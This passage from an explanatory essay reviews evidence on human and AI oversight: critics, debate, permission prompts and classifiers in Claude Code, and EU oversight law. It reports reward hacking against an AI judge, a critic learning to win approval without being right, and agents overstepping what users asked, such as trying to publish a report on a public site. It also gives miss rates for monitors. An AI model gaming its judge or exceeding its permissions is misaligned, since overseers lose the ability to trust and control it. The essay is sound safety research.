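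A later experiment shows the effect more cleanly, though with an AI as the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using only a weaker model's verdicts. The judge's approval kept rising while its verdicts became less accurate and the share of right answers fell from its peak. The researchers kept the judge fixed, so its accuracy fell because the answers changed.

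### When checking is easier than producing

Bainbridge's doubts about checking a computer's decisions apply least where an answer is hard to find but easy to verify. Factoring a large number can take a very long search, but checking the factors takes one multiplication. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) observes that RLHF takes advantage of a similar gap, since people can usually evaluate an answer faster and more easily than they can write an ideal one.

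*Counting the Bandages* offers a simple model of why the cost of checking matters so much. Suppose a draft is wrong with probability *q*, and an error takes *κ* minutes to find on average, so that the chance of missing it after *V* minutes of checking is *e*<sup>−*V*/*κ*</sup>. A missed error costs *c* minutes later on, and a found one takes *R* minutes to repair. The part of the expected cost that depends on checking is

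*V* + *q*(*c* − *R*)*e*<sup>−*V*/*κ*</sup>

A sensible reviewer stops when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of later trouble. At that point,

*qe*<sup>−*V*/*κ*</sup> = *κ*/(*c* − *R*)

The left side is the share of drafts that still contain an error after checking, and the right side does not include *q*. So a more accurate AI lets the reviewer finish sooner but leaves just as many errors, until it is so accurate that checking isn't worthwhile. With *κ* at 5 minutes, *c* at 600 and *R* at 10, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. Halving the time it takes to find an error halves that figure.

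In the model, a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find the error. That isn't true when the evidence is missing from the reviewer's material, or when the reviewer doesn't know enough to recognise the error. When the evidence is there but hard to find in a long file, an AI that points to the right page could help a lot.

### An assistant that cites the documents

Courts issue default judgments when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes to check each debt case against more than a dozen requirements, and the filings average 55 pages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. The audit found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have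 reduced the amount.

In one study, researchers built an AI assistant that states whether a case meets each of seven requirements and quotes the relevant passages. Software locates the quotations in the filings before the assistant presents them. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had ten minutes for each. The comparison covers 204 case reviews in each condition.

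Students with the assistant averaged about 93.7% accuracy across the seven requirements, compared with 88.4% for those without it. They also took 25.9% less time per requirement. The effect on errors depended on the kind of defect.

| What the defect should lead to | Defective cases | Defective cases caught, without and with AI | Valid cases accepted, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judgment | 11 | 73% → 82% | 82% → 91% |
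| A smaller judgment | 18 | 61% → 94% | 93% → 91% |
| An amended complaint | 44 | 86% → 89% | 69% → 82% |

In the top row, students caught one more defective case with the assistant's help and wrongly rejected about 17 fewer valid ones. The assistant mainly prevented false alarms, except in the middle row, where it helped students catch 17 of the 18 defects instead of 11.

The assistant cut errors most on requirements that involve searching many pages for one fact. For example, it cut errors on the debt's balance by 62%. It helped less with tracing who had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning. Students caught three of the six ownership defects both with and without it. A reviewer can use a quotation to confirm that a document contains a statement, but not to rule out a contradiction on another page.

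The assistant alone would have been right about 92.7% of the time, only a percentage point below the students who used it, and the difference was not statistically significant. So the study doesn't establish that the reviewers improved on the AI. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted some where unaided students got the answer right. Court attorneys have more experience than the students had, but less than half as much time.

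### Showing evidence without a verdict

Quotations may help more when the AI's conclusion isn't shown. Google DeepMind warned in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that raters who get an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested several displays on people fact-checking sentences written by Google's Gemini models, focusing on 280 sentences where a fact-checking AI was unsure.

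When raters saw only the AI's search results and selected evidence, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly. They did about as well as without help on sentences it had misjudged. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made them significantly worse on those misjudged sentences. Accuracy was 91.3% when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and a majority of raters with evidence decided the rest, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

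In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy. An organisation can't assume that a display will keep helping reviewers as they get better at the job.

People also have less to add on harder questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested people and GPT-5-mini on fact-finding, long documents, expert knowledge and deception. The AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of the human raters was right 49.9% of the time. The AI was wrong and the human majority right in only 8.9% of cases, so a perfect choice between them would have reached about 78%. Choosing by confidence reached 69.3%, because confidence was a poor guide to which was right. The chess managers similarly could not tell when the weaker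 program had the better move.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers on questions where it was unsure. People did 17.4 points better where the AI was right, but not significantly better where it was wrong. Splitting questions into smaller ones helped with long documents and fact-finding but didn't help people spot deception. A reviewer can verify each statement in a conversation and still misjudge whether someone in it is trying to mislead.

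Reviewers may also notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, but they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% where it was right. Even if they had changed every AI rating they disagreed with, and every change to a wrong rating had corrected it, review would have reduced errors only if the AI was wrong more than about 19% of the time.

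### A second AI as a critic

A second AI can look for faults in the first one's work instead of supplying its own answer. OpenAI tried this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that McAleese and colleagues trained to criticise code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT and rated critiques of the code. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

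CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. When reviewers edited its critiques, the results were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented problems. The reviewers therefore mainly helped by removing false alarms. McAleese and colleagues caution that the programs in their study were short, and that planted bugs differ from the mistakes a model makes naturally.

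They also ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater read the critique and, in 24% of cases, agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down supposedly flawless answers this much only 6% of the time. The critic had probably found real problems that raters missed, but the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and a persuasive critique could also have led some raters to mark down good answers.

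*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested how well weaker AI judges assess stronger models' solutions to coding and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, the share of wrong solutions the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions it rejected changed little. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first objection brought no measurable improvement.

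In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to treat the critic's disagreement as evidence and checked less itself. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and all the judges were AI systems. But human reviewers seem likely to face the same danger. If they accept a critic's objections without checking them, they are still following an AI, just a different one.

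### Letting two AIs argue

In AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks one. Proponents hope that a judge who can't find the flaw in an argument will recognise it once an opponent points it out. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, where a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), earlier experiments found that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

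Early debates gave mixed results. Elasky and colleagues note that debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge, but its advantage weakened when the judge could read the passage too. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful evidence, as the court assistant did, rather than exposing bad reasoning.

Results with people are still mixed. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, showing raters two opposing AI arguments made no significant difference, whether or not the AI's own verdict was right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the 507 participants began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy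 from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser was about 50%.

The improvement is encouraging, but people still chose the false claim 42% of the time after reading a model's best case for the true one. With roughly 100 people per condition, the final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, and having them discuss the debate before voting did not raise it further.

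AI judges sometimes do better than people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates about COVID-19 claims, while AI judges given human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time. But in Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate significantly improved only one of the five commercial models that judged without being given a prior belief.

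Debate may be more useful during training than as a one-off check. When Kenton and colleagues trained their model against a critic, the weaker judge's verdicts stayed about equally accurate throughout. The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Its accuracy also stayed near that peak, which matters because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. But the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words. In earlier trials without a limit, its critiques grew much longer and the judge sided with it on almost every answer, which suggests that the critic can also learn to win approval without being right.

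### When two models make the same mistakes

A second AI is a much weaker check if it tends to be wrong about the same things as the first. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, and the second checks the first's answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second would correctly answer 90% of the questions the first got wrong. If they make the same mistakes, it catches none. Its accuracy is 90% in both cases, so testing the second model alone wouldn't reveal the difference.

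*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess human and AI reviews of papers from Nature journals. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviews. But AI reviews overlapped much more than human ones did, so a second AI review would probably add less than a second human one.

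Different models can still catch errors that others miss. In Litvak's test, all the systems together caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, while the best one alone caught 71, though pooling their findings would also pool their false alarms. The other seven errors, which every system missed, were deletions. A reviewer with the original data might notice what was missing when another model would not.

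Carro and colleagues found a similar advantage for variety when AI judges discussed a debate. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges built from different models, but fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels built from a single model. In the single-model panels, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a correct view than to correct a wrong one. The reverse was true in the mixed panels. Mixed panels also started out more accurate, so variety may not be the only reason they did better.

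Shared mistakes are especially likely to survive when the same model supplies the training reward and later checks the output. Training will have removed many of the errors that the reward model can detect, and may have encouraged some that it can't. Developers can get a fairer test from reviewers whose verdicts they never use in training, especially if those reviewers have information that the reward model lacked.

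## Programmers approving the actions of coding agents

Raters judge an answer after a model has produced it. A coding agent also acts while it works, and some of its actions, such as deleting a database, can be impossible to undo. Many agents therefore use permission prompts, which require the user to approve a command before it runs. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code requires approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to the company's *Choose a permission mode*.

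One task can produce dozens of approval prompts, nearly all for harmless commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. That article, published in March, reported that users approved 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, put the figure at 97%. These figures alone don't prove carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of the prompts.

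### One dangerous command per session

To test whether people notice a dangerous prompt, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also tested the same commands on auto mode, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, approves or blocks actions instead of the user.

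| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone, raising the catch rate to 89.6%. The testers caught 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, but 15% of those it blocked. The two therefore tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because those looked less dangerous.

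Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Earlier research on monitoring found a similar decline, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, since even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. Some of the decline may come from differences between testers, because people who approve quickly may get through more prompts. Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random time.

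The experiment probably underestimates how careful programmers are with their own projects. The testers had no work to lose, and they could reasonably assume that a command in a test environment would do no real damage. But dangerous commands are probably much rarer in ordinary work than one per session, which makes them easier to miss. Anthropic also doesn't report whether testers would have recognised the command as dangerous if asked directly. Some may have read it without understanding it, which is a different problem from approving it without reading it.

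Anthropic also sells the product that the results favour, and agents that don't stop for approval can work for longer. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he notes that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. An artificial setting is unlikely to explain the whole gap of 75 percentage points, but the exact catch rates may not apply elsewhere.

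Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session caused and whether the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users had real work at stake, but they chose their own mode. If people keep manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advises, manually approved sessions would contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

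Many users had already stopped reviewing commands one by one. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. For these users, the classifier replaces little or no review, so comparing it with attentive manual approval matters less.

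### Needless blocks

A classifier could catch 89% of dangerous commands by blocking 89% of all commands, so the catch rate alone doesn't show that it can tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. The August report on the experiment doesn't give the rate at which either the classifier or the testers blocked harmless commands. In March, however, Anthropic had reported that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 actions from its employees' real sessions.

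File reads and edits inside the project folder normally go ahead without a check by the classifier. For riskier actions, a fast first filter leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. The first filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true share missed by the two stages together could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

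In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The classifier has to infer what the request meant, which the user already knows. This knowledge helps little when a planted command is obviously dangerous, so the August experiment may have tested people where they had least to add. The 52 actions can't be used to measure how much better people would do, though, since some were included because an employee rejected them.

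As a rough calculation, suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions that need checking, ten of them dangerous. With a catch rate of 89% and a false override rate of 0.4%, the classifier would stop about nine dangerous actions and block about 40 harmless ones. People with the testers' catch rate would answer 10,000 prompts and stop one or two dangerous actions.

If every mistake counted equally, the classifier would do more harm than good unless at least 45 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous. But a needless block usually leads to just one retry, in which the agent looks for another way to do the task. The classifier is worthwhile in this example if a dangerous action does at least 4.5 times as much harm as a needless block, which seems an easy condition to meet when the danger is losing a production database.

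The calculation combines figures from different tests, and Anthropic changed the classifier between March and August, so the current rate of needless blocks may be higher or lower. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include at least one block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false override rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one needless block, so many of Gusto's blocks could be mistakes.

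### Why users reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* argues that users most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy, and that people stop paying attention to repeated prompts about single steps.

Part of the difference probably comes from what users are reviewing. A plan describes what the agent will do in ordinary language, so users can compare it with what they wanted. A single command is often harder to judge because users may not know why the agent needs it. Users also see far fewer plans than prompts, and they can change a plan easily because the agent has not done the work yet.

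However, the rejection rates don't show that people catch more errors in plans. A user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or forgot to mention a requirement. If 39% of plans need changes and only 3% of commands do, users could be reviewing both equally well. A fairer test would put the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a permission prompt for others, then compare how many in each group stopped it.

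A user who reviews a plan also can't catch an action the plan leaves out. In one session at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt. The user would have had no reason to object to a sensible plan for the upload, because the agent turned to the public site only after the upload failed.

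People may also defer to an agent about strategy. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with a coding agent and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

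Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. The specialists also worked through the decisions with the agent rather than just accepting or rejecting a finished plan. But if a coin flip can largely determine an expert's choice of method, the expert's approval is weak evidence of independent judgement.

### Approving automatically and interrupting more

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they more often let it act without approving each command, but they also interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), and experienced users in about 9%.

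Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions could rise even if users paid no more attention, because a user who has turned off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent at the next prompt and has to interrupt it instead. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. The technology news site The Decoder concludes from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

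Only some interruptions correct mistakes. Across all users, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same shares apply to experienced users, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns. This doesn't show what share of mistakes they catch, because nobody knows how many turns needed context or corrections.

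For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers said they set limits in advance, planned with the agent and reviewed the finished code, but rarely monitored the agent while it was working. Most never set out to read its reasoning.

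The researchers suggest that monitoring seemed unnecessary because these developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and agents have since worked for longer stretches. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Watching closely for 45 minutes is much harder than glancing at a short task, so developers may not be monitoring more even though agents do more.

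The developers also took shortcuts when reviewing finished code. Some assumed that the agent had done what its plan described, or that code was correct if it passed the tests. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, every seeded error had passed the automatic checks. One developer in the interviews released a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

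Others reviewed code more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that other parts of a larger system would depend on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, provided developers notice when people start relying on a prototype.

### What people still oversee in auto mode

Auto mode removes human approval of most individual commands. People can still oversee the agent by setting its rules, approving its plans and reviewing its finished work. How much oversight is left depends on how well they do these things, and there is much less evidence about that than about permission prompts.

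Developers often write instructions such as "never commit secrets" in a file that the agent reads, but the agent can fail to follow them, so a developer may think an action is blocked when it isn't. A deny rule in Claude Code's settings, by contrast, blocks matching actions in every mode. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared developers' written security rules with these built-in controls. An automated classification found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules, and human labelling suggested that the true share was well below that. Some rules have no equivalent because permission settings can match a command or file name but can't inspect what a file contains.

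Developers who review finished work can test the code before releasing it. But they have more to review as agents spend less time waiting for approval. Anthropic reports that users at business customers that adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes. If their reviewers had no extra time, they would have to spend 20% less time on each change. People who adopt auto mode may be more productive anyway, so the mode may account for only part of the increase.

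*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that human attention now limits how much the company's agents can accomplish. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes roughly 90% of the code in the team that develops Claude Code, and the team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. One proposed change went through more than 50 rounds of automated review overnight. A person who approves a change after such a process is relying heavily on how well the automated review works.

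Reviewing finished work also comes too late to stop irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic estimated in a February report that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible. The figure is approximate because a model made the estimate without seeing the full context of each action. If it is roughly right, requiring approval for every irreversible action would produce fewer than one prompt per hundred actions.

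The February report argues against requiring people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The later experiment with testers supports that argument, but neither study measured how many errors people catch by monitoring and intervening, so the experiment doesn't support the report's suggestion that this works better.

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers rely on. In March it said that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review there. The testers' results do not contradict this advice, because someone who knows the system and checks a few important commands has a very different task from a tester clicking through dozens of routine ones. Anthropic has not published a catch rate for this careful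 review, so a company that relies on it should measure its own with seeded errors.

Users can follow this advice without going back to constant prompts. Claude Code lets them write an "ask" rule, which requires a person's approval for matching actions even in auto mode. A company could also send people the actions that the classifier flags. In the earlier example, with ten dangerous actions among 10,000, the classifier would flag about 49, and nine of those would be dangerous. People would then need to reject nearly one action in five, compared with one in a thousand if they reviewed everything. They would not see the dangerous action that the classifier missed, so the most damaging commands need an ask rule or a deny rule as well.

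## Laws that require human oversight

Users of Claude Code can decide how much of an agent's work to review, but organisations in the European Union will have less choice when they use AI for purposes classed as high-risk by the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists scoring exams, sorting CVs and credit scoring as examples. EU data protection law already restricts decisions that a machine makes alone.

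### What Article 14 requires

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected results
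- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 of the EU AI Act allows a system to act without a person approving every output, as long as someone monitors it. Riskier and more autonomous systems need stronger oversight. The article lists what the people overseeing a system must be able to do, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch or a limit on how many correct outputs they may wrongly change.

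A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because pairs of students in Skitka's flight experiment did no better than individuals. The EDPS distinguishes between a second person who checks the first one's decision and two people who decide without knowing each other's answers. Article 14 doesn't clearly require the second arrangement, and even then both people may see the same suggested match.

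EU or national lawmakers can also waive the two-person rule for police, border, migration and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. Someone could lose their liberty because of a false match in those fields, so the exception may remove the second check where people need it most.

### Who must do what, and from when

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company that sells exam-grading software would have to make it possible to override a grade, and a school would have to choose suitable teachers and allow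 them to do so.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires reviewers to have competence, authority and "necessary support", but its rule on assigning them doesn't mention time, feedback or independent information. A court could read "necessary support" as including these, though a school that gave teachers 20 seconds per exam could argue that the phrase doesn't cover them.

Neither duty applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

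| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as education, employment and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules, partly because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. It also weakened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so providers and deployers now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

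The missing standards matter because the law presumes that a system complies if it follows them. According to the European Parliament's briefing, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. A future standard on human oversight could largely determine what "effectively" means in practice.

### Decisions that only look human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. If an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

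The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add an employee who clicks "approve". EU data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines finalised in 2018. Under those guidelines, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

Courts have also examined what staff actually do. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered how Uber deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic.

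The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay their debts, and banks use these scores when deciding on loans. The agency argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this can apply even when someone at the bank has real power to decide otherwise.

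A power to override is therefore not enough to take a decision outside Article 22. But how heavily people depend on a score does not show whether they catch its errors. A loan officer who checks every file will nearly always agree with a score that is nearly always right. Distinguishing that officer from one who accepts the score without checking requires evidence of how they decided, and Laux and Ruschemeier think an outsider can almost never prove that a person really made a decision.

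They also conclude that an organisation could do everything Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act require and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. The Act concerns how providers design systems and how deployers organise oversight, whereas the court in SCHUFA looked at the whole process of granting a loan.

### Can the law make people aware of their own bias?

Automation bias is the only psychological bias the AI Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name any. Article 14 places the duty to address this bias on the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions. The deployer controls the reviewer's workload, training and working conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers have a matching duty, because the competence and support required by Article 26 should include whatever reviewers need to resist automation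 bias, though this isn't explicit in Article 26.

Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that providers may treat a notice in the manual as enough to meet the duty. Skitka's experiments suggest that such a reminder would do little. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this narrow reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so someone has to check whether the measures work. Their interpretation is reasonable, but courts have not yet tested it.

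Proving a breach would be hard. One wrong approval is weak evidence of automation bias, because careful reviewers miss errors too. Laux and Ruschemeier expect regulators and courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could check time stamps for signs of inattention.

Sometimes people also disagree about what the right output was. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a recruitment tool whose provider considers it fair if the selection rate for women is at least 80% of the rate for men. If the tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, and the tool fails the provider's test. Selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 100%. A reviewer who accepts the original list may be deferring to the machine, or may sensibly think the numbers are too small to be good evidence of unfairness. EU discrimination law relies less on fixed ratios than on context, so the provider's threshold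 doesn't settle whether the list was fair.

A provider could also reduce automation bias by making reviewers suspicious of everything, but they would then override more correct recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have preferred some human error to letting machines take over decisions. A person who loses a benefit because a caseworker overrode a correct recommendation may not share that preference. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to current research on all the relevant biases, including people's tendency to distrust algorithms that are more accurate than they are.

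### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that, on the evidence, people can't provide the oversight these policies require. Some policies forbid solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input. All of them depend on the person noticing when the algorithm is wrong.

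Green also argues that, besides failing to help, these policies do harm by making it easier for an agency to adopt a system it should have rejected. The agency can answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Both the agency and the vendor can then avoid responsibility for the algorithm's errors.

The AI Act exempts some systems in sensitive fields from its high-risk rules if they aren't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". The provider decides whether its own system qualifies, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that no authority checks this in advance. A system can therefore escape the rules meant to ensure careful human review because its provider assumes the review will be careful.

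Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The EDPS similarly recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment. It argues that some systems, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, should be rejected however good the reviewers are.

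Green's first argument is too general if it means that people can never oversee algorithms. Allegheny County's workers noticed many scores that were too low, and the Colorado teams seem to have used their scores well. But the bail judges mostly made things worse, and nobody could have predicted which group would do well from the legal power to override. This supports his proposal to make agencies provide evidence before deployment. Approval before deployment has limits too, because an algorithm can deteriorate later and elected representatives can approve a bad one. Agencies would have to keep testing their reviewers after approval.

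### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. The EDPS reports that US accident investigators blamed the driver's distraction, but also found that Uber had not done enough to make sure its drivers were supervising the car. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. The driver was clearly at fault, yet Uber had given one person a long, monotonous monitoring job, a kind of work that research since the 1950s had shown people do badly.

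The AI Act puts its oversight duties on providers and deployers, which gives individual reviewers some protection. But an employer can still discipline the person whose name is on a decision, and even an excellent reviewer will regularly give the employer grounds to do so. A reviewer who handles 1,000 outputs a day, 1% of them wrong, and catches 90% of the errors will still approve about one wrong output a day.

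Holding people accountable can be fair and useful. It improved students' performance with an unreliable aid in one of the experiments described earlier. It works best for things that a reviewer can control, such as opening the file. The EDPS recommends that when a controller misses an alert, investigators also ask why the system produced so many alerts and why the procedures didn't help.

### Reasons for review other than accuracy

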